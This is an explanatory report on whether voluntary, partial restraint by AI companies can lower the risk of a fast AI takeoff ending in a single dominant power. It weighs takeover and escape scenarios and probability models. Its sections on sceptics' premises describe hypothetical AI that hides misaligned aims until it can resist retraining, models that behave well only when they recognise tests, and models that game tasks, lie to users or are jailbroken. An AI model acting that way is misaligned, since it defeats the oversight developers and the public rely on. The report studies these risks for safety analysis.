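# Can piecemeal, voluntary restraint by AI developers reduce the risk of a fast-takeoff singleton?

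## What is a fast-takeoff singleton, and what counts as piecemeal restraint?

A fast-takeoff singleton is a hypothetical outcome in which one artificial intelligence (AI) system improves so quickly that no rival can keep up, and the system, or the company or state that commands it, ends up controlling the world. "Takeoff" is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Piecemeal restraint means that some AI companies slow down, or adopt one safety measure at a time, without a scheme that covers everyone. People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether such restraint reduces it. Sceptics fear that one careless project could undo everyone else's caution, while defenders think that caution gains time and can influence what rivals and governments do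 next.

### Takeoff and its speeds

People commonly measure the speed of a takeoff by the calendar or by the economy. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses the calendar. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the book defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Decades give governments time to negotiate treaties and engineers time to test safeguards and improve on those that fail, whereas in a few days people can do little more than carry out a plan they have already made. For judging restraint, a somewhat longer cutoff than Bostrom's is more useful. This report counts a takeoff as fast if it lasts days to months, which is too short for lawmakers or rivals to respond or for repeated trial and error.

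The economic test comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's post *Takeoff Speeds*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* dates to 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. Even a slow takeoff requires average growth of about 19 percent a year over four years, whereas an economy growing at 3 percent a year needs about 23 years to double. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, reports that Christiano compares a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

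A simple model, which Christiano gave in reply to the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, makes the test concrete. Suppose AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output equals human output, because the total goes from two units to four. Four years earlier AI output was about one eighty-first of a unit. The total has therefore almost doubled over those four years through AI alone, and ordinary growth carries it past the mark. The takeoff is slow, but only just. Now let AI output grow tenfold a year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the four years before it look nearly normal. By the test this takeoff is fast, although AI output grew at a perfectly steady rate. The test is therefore best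 read as a measure of economic warning: how much the world will have changed before the change becomes overwhelming. (Christiano, who had earlier given a fast takeoff on this test a 30 percent chance, raised that to 40 to 50 percent in the same reply, mostly for cases close to the boundary.)

The speed of a takeoff is also different from its continuity. CeSIA points out that very rapid progress can follow a smooth curve that forecasters could extend, while slow progress can come in jumps that surprise everyone. A company that wants to stop at a danger sign needs to see the sign before the danger arrives, so restraint works better in a smooth takeoff than in a jumpy one of the same length.

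The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Whether this loop accelerates or slows down depends on whether each new model's added research ability outweighs any added difficulty in finding further improvements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and adds "We are not there yet." Before that point, AI can still speed up its own development to varying degrees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with AI's own help, according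 to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* repeats this definition. A project could have this advantage without using it, so having it does not mean that the project already controls the world.

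The American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 is the standard historical test of the idea. Readers debated it in 2014 in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle the question because the United States did not try. If it did have a decisive strategic advantage, it lost that advantage without forming a singleton.

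*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The definition is broad enough to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that did little more than keep the peace, and even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. All of them would be able to solve global coordination problems, including arms races.

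A singleton is not bad by definition, and Bostrom listed some advantages. The special danger is that nothing outside it can correct it. When one state ruins itself, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and its neighbours remain as examples of how to do better. If a singleton goes bad, no independent state is left to overtake it, take in its people or serve as a better example, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

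### Fast, single and catastrophic

The fear of a fast-takeoff singleton combines three claims: takeoff will be fast, one project will win, and its victory will be catastrophic, meaning that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People often argue for one of these claims and assume the others.

A fast takeoff need not have one winner, because the outcome depends on how long the leader's lead is compared with the takeoff. If two companies are a week apart and each needs three months to go from human-level AI to something vastly beyond it, the follower will be a week from finishing when the leader finishes. Unless most of the gain comes in the last few days, the leader will have little time to shut the follower out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the usual gap between American AI companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models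 at no more than six to twelve months, as WSOC-TV reported. With gaps like these, a one-week takeoff would probably be over before the second company began its own, while a two-year takeoff would have several companies in it at once. In a comment under Grace's post, Christiano wrote that very fast gains would give their owner a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised everyone. Without such gains, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's.

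One project might also win without a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued for this from historical cases. If AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a six-month lead equals 5 to 50 years of industrial progress, and an army with equipment 50 years newer than its enemy's has an enormous advantage. The argument is suggestive at best. Within months, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, decided that one of the post's key arguments had an important flaw. The later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates that argument in a better form, explains the flaw and revises Kokotajlo's overall view.

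A singleton also doesn't have to be catastrophic. A company might build an obedient superintelligence, use it to stop dangerous projects elsewhere, and hand control to a democratic world republic of the kind Bostrom described. It would be unwise to count on this, but the idea of a singleton allows it. A catastrophe could also happen without a singleton, for example if an AI brought down civilisation in an attack that destroyed the AI too.

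How restraint could help depends on the speed of takeoff and the number of projects that win. If several projects complete a fast takeoff at about the same time, a company that held back a little may still be around to check the others. If one project wins after a slow takeoff, governments will have had years to intervene, and early voluntary steps could have shown them how. The argument that restraint is futile is strongest when takeoff is fast and the only winner is a project that took no care.

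### Who, or what, is in control

In one version of the singleton, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and nobody, including those developers, controls it. Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control. Misalignment is a technical problem that takes time to fix. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for restraint on the grounds that people will eventually fail if they never have enough time to make the next generation of AI safe before they build it. Delays and extra testing address this danger directly, provided that someone uses the time to work on safety. But they directly benefit only the models of the company that adopts them. Other companies' models become safer only if those companies use its safety methods or slow down too.

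In another version, the danger comes from the owners of an AI that does what they want. A government or a handful of executives could use an obedient AI to make themselves impossible to remove. More months of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the aims people intend, would not reduce this danger and could even make the AI more dependable for them. Other measures help more, such as letting outsiders see who gives the AI its orders, or protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A leading developer that slows down also shrinks its lead. Whether this is good depends on who is second, and Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

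Carlsmith worries that many schemes for compulsory international restraint would concentrate power, because somebody has to control AI development to enforce the rules. A step that makes a misaligned singleton less likely can therefore make a human-controlled one more likely, and an estimate of the risk has to count both effects. A company that slows down by itself creates much less danger of concentrating power.

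### Sorting restraint

Capability restraint means building, using or releasing more capable AI later or more slowly than one could. It is voluntary when no law compels it. More broadly, voluntary restraint also includes costly safety measures that do not slow anything down. The boundary between voluntary and compelled restraint is not sharp. Carlsmith notes that once countries start offering each other rewards and threatening penalties, what matters is the whole set of incentives, and the same goes for a company that acts because it expects a law or a lawsuit.

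Developers can also restrain themselves alone or together. In Carlsmith's account, a developer acting alone can "burn a lead", using its margin over the next company to work on safety while staying ahead, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. It can burn a lead only until the next company catches up. It can stay out of the race indefinitely, but the companies still racing will continue to create the risk.

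Finally, restraint can be partial or comprehensive, both in which developers it covers and in which of their activities it covers. A rule restricting public releases by every company would still let those companies use their newest models privately, which is the use that matters for recursive self-improvement.

Four examples show how the distinctions work.

| Step | Voluntary or compelled? | Alone or coordinated? | Partial or comprehensive? |
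|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a training run | Voluntary | Alone | Partial: one company's next model |
| Withholding a finished model | Voluntary | Alone | Partial: private use may continue |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Voluntary so far | Mostly alone | Partial: they see only the companies that let them in |
| A treaty | Voluntary for states, compulsory for their companies | Coordinated | Comprehensive only if every capable state joins |

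In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, halting its rollout on September 28, 2026, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Outside evaluators are a less obvious case because their presence alone doesn't slow development. They belong on the list because they can check whether a company keeps its promises, which its rivals and its government would otherwise have to take on trust. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data by invitation. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants the law to go further by requiring independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's, and giving regulators the power to block training. Outside evaluation would then be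 compulsory instead of voluntary.

A treaty to restrain the most capable AI has so far only been proposed. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by Scher and colleagues (2025) in which the United States and China would both willingly join a treaty to halt further progress. Under another plan, "AI 2040", which Kokotajlo discussed on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, the two countries would open their AI research to each other to delay superintelligence. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, several leading AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump in which they committed to policing their own models. This agreement falls between a treaty and a lone company's decision because the restraint is coordinated but still voluntary and partial.

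### The question

None of the voluntary steps above would be enough by itself to prevent a catastrophe, and hardly anyone claims otherwise. The question is whether such steps lower the probability of catastrophe, and by how much. Let *f* be the chance that takeoff is fast. Let *a* be the amount by which a step lowers the chance of catastrophe if takeoff is fast, and *b* the amount if it is not. If the step leaves *f* itself unchanged, the overall reduction is

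*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*.

For example, with invented values of 40 percent for *f*, zero for *a* and 2 percentage points for *b*, the step lowers the total risk by 1.2 points. A sceptic who shows that restraint is useless in a fast takeoff has shown only that *a* is zero. To show that restraint is useless altogether, the sceptic must also show that a fast takeoff is nearly certain or that *b* is zero. Either *a* or *b* could also be negative if a careful company's delay lets a careless one take the lead, and a step that slows AI research might change *f* too.

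## Why might small safety steps make no difference?

The argument that restraint achieves nothing in a fast takeoff (*a* = 0 in the formula above) has five premises. One unsafe project is enough to cause a catastrophe. Once an AI or its owner has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody gets a second attempt. Safety methods developed on weaker AI will fail on much stronger AI. Partial progress on safety is no better than none. Finally, companies that hold back today will stop doing so when they are closest to gaining a decisive advantage.

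A sceptic doesn't need all five premises. If everyone knew that safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) required thirty more years of research, a six-week delay would be useless whether there were one project or fifty. But most of the premises are easiest to believe in a weak form, which supports only the conclusion that small steps are insufficient, and hardly anybody disputes that.

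The best-known advocate of something close to the full argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He declined to sign a March 2023 open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He wrote in TIME that the letter asked for too little, and that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary.

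Others have made the case more soberly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, that "if only cautious actors stop, other parties will continue the march toward superintelligence." Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, a set of proposals from the campaign group Control AI, called voluntary commitments by AI companies "an inappropriate and insufficient response" to the risk of extinction. All these writers object to steps that are small and optional, and want much more restraint than companies have offered.

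### One unsafe project is enough

Dewey (2015) argues in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* that if every AI project carries some risk of a catastrophic fast takeoff, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. In the simplest case, each project independently carries the same risk *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

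If 20 projects each carry a 5 percent risk, humanity has a 36 percent chance of survival. If half of them take extra care and halve their risk, the chance rises to 46 percent. That gain is large, but it shrinks as projects multiply because both chances fall towards zero. After 60 projects, the chances are 5 percent without the extra care and 10 percent with it. After 100, they are 0.6 percent and 2.2 percent.

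Dewey therefore identified four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period of risk: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that would act on its own authority to prevent further dangerous takeoffs, an AI that a project would use as a tool for the same purpose, and some other decisive technological advantage. All except international coordination would give one project or machine the power to stop everybody else, which comes close to creating one singleton to avoid a worse one. Dewey also thought that many projects might be unable or unwilling to adopt a robust solution to controlling AI, in which case a strategy that works only if everyone is careful would fail.

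Small steps are worth more if something might eventually end the danger. If that happens after the twentieth project, the extra ten percentage points are permanent. Delay can also help, by reducing the number of projects that start before then. Suppose a treaty that would end the danger is five years away and a new project starts every six months. Ten projects will run first, and humanity has a 60 percent chance of reaching the treaty. If developers start only one project a year, five will run first, and the chance is 77 percent.

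Slowing AI development reduces the risk only if whatever ends the danger arrives on a schedule that doesn't depend on AI progress. If a powerful, well-controlled AI is to end the danger, a general slowdown delays that AI too, and developers may make about as many risky attempts before it arrives as they would have made anyway. The case for delay is therefore stronger for people who expect politics to end the danger than for those who expect a good AI to do so.

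The steady slide towards zero also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the projects' risks are independent, which they may well not be, because all the projects face the same technical problem. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is easy to control, so that no project carries any risk, and an even chance that it is hard, so that each carries 10 percent. The average risk of a single project is still 5 percent, but the chance of surviving twenty is 56 percent, and it never drops below 50 percent however many projects follow. The second assumption is that the risk per project stays constant. If the first project carries a 5 percent risk and each later one carries a tenth less than the one before, the chance of survival levels off at about 60 percent. Companies can choose to share safety methods, which is one way to make the risk fall like this.

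One reckless project can be enough to cause the catastrophe, which limits what everyone else's caution can achieve, but the safety of the other projects still makes a great difference. If one project out of twenty carries a 60 percent risk, humanity's chance of survival is at most 40 percent, even if the other nineteen are perfectly safe. If each of the nineteen carries a 5 percent risk, the chance falls to 15 percent.

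These calculations assume that every project gets to finish. In a race to a singleton, the first project to finish may prevent the others from finishing, and then the outcome depends largely on who is first. A careful developer that slows down might let a careless one take its place. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a halt by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

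Dewey's conclusion resembles a more general argument about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. According to *Summary high risk low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that humanity is probably not in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will give way to a much safer one. If the danger never ends, reducing it now is probably not overwhelmingly valuable, because later dangers will cancel most of the gain. But this argument concerns the very long run. Even if the danger never ended, halving the risk of half the projects would raise the expected number of projects before disaster from 20 to about 27. With one project a year, everyone alive would gain about seven more years of life, during which somebody might find a way to end the danger.

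### Nobody gets a second attempt

Engineers make most things safe partly by learning from failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and the manufacturer changes the next one. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would end this process. In TIME, Yudkowsky argued that humanity could not learn from a failed first attempt at superhuman intelligence, because nobody would survive it.

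Whether a failure is final depends on how much power the AI has when it fails. People could lose control of one AI without losing control of the world, particularly if several companies have AI of similar strength and some of it still does what its owners want. The premise that one failure is final is strongest if the takeoff is short compared with the leading company's head start, because the first AI to escape then has no equal. In a longer takeoff, people may survive several serious accidents.

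Even where the premise is true, it is an odd reason to think small steps are worthless, because each bit of preparation matters more when there are fewer attempts. Suppose a safety method has a 50 percent chance of working on any one attempt. With three attempts, people have an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If extra preparation raises the chance per attempt to 60 percent, their overall chance rises by only 6 points, to 93.6 percent, because they would probably have succeeded anyway. With a single attempt, the same preparation raises their chance by the full 10 points.

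A sceptic will answer that preparation counts only if it is for the right thing. Paul Christiano took up this point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but expects researchers to learn a lot before that try. If he is right, "no second attempt" is true only of the last and most dangerous stage, and developers can have as many attempts as they like at the earlier ones. They may still not learn the right lessons from those attempts.

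### Safety methods may fail on stronger AI

Small safety steps may make no difference because an AI too weak to escape human control has good reason to cooperate whatever its aims are. Even if it doesn't share its developers' aims, it may cooperate because it understands that resistance would fail and that they would retrain it. Behavioural tests can't then distinguish it from an AI that does share their aims. The difference might first appear when the AI is strong enough to resist successfully, when it is too late for developers to use the information. Scher and colleagues make a similar, more general point that the much harder alignment problems will probably appear only at levels of ability where humanity could not recover from getting them wrong.

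A practical worry is that developers may be unable to test reliably for dangerous abilities. Most companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, depend on checking whether a model has those abilities yet. In *Taking control*, a later version of the 2023 proposals, Miotti (2025) objects that this would require a complete list of dangerous scenarios, a complete list of dangerous abilities and a reliable test for each, and that none of these exists. People regularly discover new abilities in models that millions already use. Miotti adds that the safeguards are missing too. In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know what would be needed to control the most advanced models the policy described.

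But some alignment problems have turned up early. Scher and colleagues list several in models available in 2025. Users could get round the models' restrictions with cleverly worded requests. Models found ways to score well on tasks without doing what their developers wanted, and some lied to users. The MIRI team argues that if companies cannot solve these easy problems, they are unlikely to solve the hard ones. That is a fair inference about the companies' present skill, but the failures also show that not every problem stays hidden until AI becomes strong. Researchers can study lying in a model too weak to do much harm by it, and can test whether a remedy that works on one generation of models still works on the next.

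Researchers can also simulate the dangerous situation by testing how a weak model behaves when it appears able to misbehave undetected. These tests lose their value if stronger models learn to recognise them and behave well in them. Nobody knows how serious this problem will become, and it seems to be the best remaining argument for the premise. A remedy might make a model behave honestly or only teach it to recognise when it is being observed, and a developer in a hurry could have trouble telling which.

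The premise makes *a* zero only if it rules out any transfer of methods from today's models to far stronger AI. Suppose a method would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it transferred, and there is a one in five chance that it does. In expectation, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 points. People who are pessimistic about transfer should value the method less, but few of them can claim to know that it is worth nothing.

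How much carries over also depends on the size of the steps. If developers train a new generation of models every two months, a year-long takeoff includes about six generations, each of which they can check against the last, while a week-long takeoff includes none. Christiano has become less confident that takeoff will be gradual. According to a comment under *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, he now gives only a 40 percent chance to a takeoff that is slow by the economic test. A takeoff that is fast by that test could still span several generations of models, so his estimate doesn't settle how much time developers will have to learn, but it does suggest that a fast takeoff deserves more weight than it did a few years ago.

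### Is safety all or nothing?

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, illustrates this premise with alchemy. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* argues that an international collaboration of alchemists cannot turn lead into gold any more than one alchemist can. On this view, a slightly more careful AI company, like a slightly more careful alchemist, still lacks the knowledge it needs to succeed, and falling just short has the same result as not trying.

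Even if this is correct, and there is some amount of safety research below which everyone dies and above which everyone lives, partial progress can still be worth something, because nobody knows where the threshold is. Let *T* be the safety time needed beyond what developers would have taken anyway. A delay of length *t* saves the world if *T* is no greater than *t*, so the value of the delay is the probability that this is true. If *T* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 years, a one-year delay adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival. Six weeks, the shortest delay that Anthropic announced for its next model in November 2026, would add about 1.2 points if it delayed the whole world by six weeks and people used the time for safety research.

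A delay will either save everyone or save no one, but its expected value still changes smoothly with its length. A sceptic can miss this by relying on a single estimate of the problem's difficulty. Someone who is sure that the world needs exactly five more years will see no use in one, while someone who thinks five years is the middle of a wide range will see some use in every month. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against this kind of mistake in judging what extra work on a problem would achieve.

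The even spread from 0 to 10 years is only a convenient assumption, though, and the answer changes a good deal under others. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that getting from the first proposals for artificial intelligence to the AI of 2023 took more than 60 years, and that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. Suppose someone largely agrees, gives a 90 percent chance to *T* being longer than ten years, and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over the first ten. For them, a year's delay is worth 1 percentage point, and six weeks about 0.12 of a point.

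Another approach assumes that we don't know even the scale of the problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how to prioritise research, argued that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, the expected benefit of working on it often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. On a logarithmic view, a problem is as likely to need 1 to 10 years of work as 10 to 100, so extra time is worth most when little would otherwise be available.

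The table shows this for a problem that needs between 1 and 100 years in total, where the total is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 years as between 2 and 4, or within any other doubling in that range.

| Safety time the world would have anyway | Gain from one more year | Gain from six more weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 years | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 years | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |

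If superintelligence is two years away, the results are close to those of the even spread. The case for small delays is therefore stronger when the danger is near, which is also when a sceptic is most likely to call them pointless. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that the logarithmic rule follows from assuming that a problem's importance and tractability stay the same however much work people have already done. That might not be true of alignment research, because a few decisive discoveries could make it suddenly easier, or the early work could turn out to be useless.

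A known minimum for the extra safety time needed would do more to weaken the case for small steps. In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt considered a task with one part of completely unknown difficulty and a long, routine part with a difficulty of 1,000 units. The probability of finishing the whole task in fewer than 1,000 units should then be zero. Similarly, suppose the extra safety time needed is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 13 years. A delay of six weeks or one year is then worth nothing by itself, but each year from the fourth to the thirteenth adds 10 percentage points to the chance of having enough time. The value of each step therefore depends on the others, and a company's one-year delay would be valuable if added to three years that other companies or governments had secured.

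Nobody has shown that there is a minimum below which safety steps make no difference, and the leading sceptics don't claim there is. Yudkowsky wrote that the six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and was "an improvement on the margin". His main objection was that it was far too small a step to be worth presenting as the solution. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last for decades, say that a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially" compared with the present race, though it might also not be enough.

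Even if a delay lowers the risk of extinction, the reduction may be too small to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that a world without superintelligence also faces other existential risks. About 7 million people would die during a six-week delay. If a safe superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.09 of a percentage point to save as many lives as were lost. The 1.2 points from the even spread are far above that threshold, while the pessimist's 0.12 is only just above it. On these figures, somebody who thinks the alignment problem is nearly hopeless has less reason to want a short delay than somebody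 who thinks it is merely hard.

More than survival is at stake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against treating preparation for advanced AI as all or nothing, because very rapid technological progress would bring many other challenges. If people solve alignment, they will still have to decide who controls the AI and what legal limits those people face. Partial progress on those questions is possible, so extra months could improve the outcome even if they didn't affect whether humanity survives.

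### Restraint gives way when the prize is nearest

Developers give up much less by taking small safety steps now than they would on the verge of superintelligence, when a delay of a few weeks might decide who dominates the world. A company's good behaviour now may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave then.

The wording of the companies' own policies gives some support to this. Miotti complains that, in the 2023 versions, the company decided how much risk was acceptable, and no outside body could enforce its promises. The company could also drop its restrictions if it judged that a competitor was creating an unacceptably high risk. Such a clause is sensible in one respect, since a careful company may do no good by standing aside when a reckless rival is about to win. But two companies can each regard the other as reckless, and if both invoke the clause in good faith, the restraint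 will disappear in the race it was meant for. Miotti also notes that the policies did not oblige a company to say what it would do if it found that a model was dangerous.

The *If Anyone Builds It* website also concludes from two disasters in 1986, perhaps not entirely seriously, that "three delays seems to be the human limit". NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after three delays, and the crew died. Three months later, the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their disastrous test after three earlier attempts had come to nothing. Anyone in charge of restraining AI would have to refuse thousands of research proposals over decades, while scientists promised cures for cancer if the rules were relaxed.

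This is thin evidence. Both cases come from the history of disasters, and a fair count would include launches and tests that managers delayed four times and then carried out safely or gave up. The count is also not straightforward. According to the notes on the page, NASA postponed the launch three times and called it off once, and one of the postponements, about a month earlier, was due to a different mission. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are less confident about how institutions behave than about machine intelligence. Their point about repeated refusals does not depend on the number three, however, because Dewey's arithmetic applies to regulators as well as to projects. If a committee has a 1 percent chance of wrongly approving each dangerous proposal, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred without a mistake.

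Some critics of the companies conclude from this that small steps now are the wrong kind of restraint. *A frontier AI company should shut down* questions why companies that believe they must race at full speed today would behave differently later, and whether they could slow down enough if alignment turned out to be hard. Closing the most safety-conscious company would end its safety research, but the post argues that such research isn't doing much to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. As an alternative, it suggests that the company could spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out. The post accepts that restraint will probably fail later, and treats that as a reason for a very large voluntary step now.

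Earlier restraint would keep most of its value even if companies abandoned caution later. If a company takes an extra year for safety in 2026 and drops all caution in 2028, its researchers still have whatever they learned in that year. How much that is worth depends on how much people can learn from weaker AI. Extra time early on is probably worth less than extra time later, when researchers can test their methods directly on the dangerous model. So a sceptic can reasonably say that companies will give up the most useful weeks.

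Some steps are meant to address this weakness. A waiting period, for example, forbids a developer for a fixed time from using a new model to build more capable ones. It applies when the temptation to do so is greatest, and outside evaluators could report a violation at once. A company can still abandon a voluntary rule, but that is harder when outsiders are watching, and a rule required by law is harder still to abandon.

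### Could safeguards make the eventual failure worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further than the other sceptics and argue that safety measures are dangerous if certain assumptions hold. Suppose a climber is certain to fall, and four feet above the ground she asks for chalk to help her grip the rock. The chalk will only postpone the fall until she is higher up. It is kinder to refuse, because she will break a few bones if she falls from four feet but die if she falls from a hundred.

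The three philosophers apply this to AI in four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning something like an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to occur eventually. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be. Third, safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure by letting development continue longer without an accident. Fourth, people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows from these premises that people shouldn't make AI safer.

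The authors present this argument as a philosophical puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, but they find it hard to refute. One objection is that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They reply that all safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, whose reliability has a limit. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as a smaller bullseye is harder to hit, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance between them would fluctuate, and a brief lapse would be more destructive the later it came. They respond similarly to proposals to limit the damage from a failure rather than prevent it.

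Two of their assumptions are doubtful in a fast takeoff. The first is that failure is certain. This follows from Dewey's model if the risk of each project stays constant forever, but not if the risks shrink quickly enough or something ends the dangerous period. The second is that later failures are always worse. If a climber is already high enough for a fall to be fatal, falling from higher up is no worse. They acknowledge that their argument applies only below the maximum level of damage, if there is one, although they suggest that AI could do worse things than kill everyone. If any failure after the start of takeoff would mean extinction, a safeguard that postpones it does no additional harm and gives people some more years of life.

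The argument also covers only the first failure. The paper gives an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack much worse, because the town is now the first place destroyed. Yet saving the village is clearly right. The paper's reply is that the AI case is less clear, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless. The destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safeguards could also bring the final disaster forward, if AI that seems safe attracts more investment and so develops faster. The paper accepts, however, that the overall effect is complicated in such cases.

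Whether a safeguard saves lives therefore depends on how people respond to the small failure. Suppose that without a safeguard AI fails early and kills 100,000 people, and that with the safeguard it fails later and kills 10 million. If the early failure would have led governments to stop development, or shown engineers how to prevent the later one, the safeguard has caused 9.9 million more deaths. If the later failure would have happened anyway, the safeguard has saved 100,000 lives. The argument against safeguards assumes that people learn from small disasters or stop because of them. Cappelen and colleagues are themselves sceptical about learning from failure when others use it to argue for safeguards. A sceptic who holds that nothing learned on weak AI carries over to strong AI can't argue that engineers would learn from the small disaster, and has to argue that it would persuade people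 to stop.

The argument is strongest against voluntary safeguards that make a powerful model acceptable to release or use. It is much weaker against capability restraint, such as postponing the training of the next model, which keeps a company's AI less powerful for longer. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. In practice, safeguards and restraint are hard to separate, because a company that delays a model usually spends the time on safeguards for it and then resumes building more powerful AI.

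## How fast might takeoff be, and could developers slow it?

The speed of takeoff depends partly on how companies use their newest models, though the sceptics' argument treats it as outside developers' control. A company that delays using a new model for AI research may lower *f*, the chance that takeoff is fast, and also improve the odds if it is fast. How much a delay can achieve depends on how strongly advances in AI speed up further AI research.

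### The software feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Further progress would have to come from software, which they define as everything except hardware, including training methods, model design, data selection, and the tools built around a finished model. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but researchers find the easy improvements first.

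Their toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, they take three months and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes less than five weeks, and the infinite series of doublings would finish within eight months of the start. Physical limits would stop it long before that, but nobody knows how far above human ability those limits are.

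Whether software progress speeds up depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort so far. Each doubling of software takes 2 to the power (1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if *r* is above 1, come at a steady pace if it is 1, and slow down if it is below 1.

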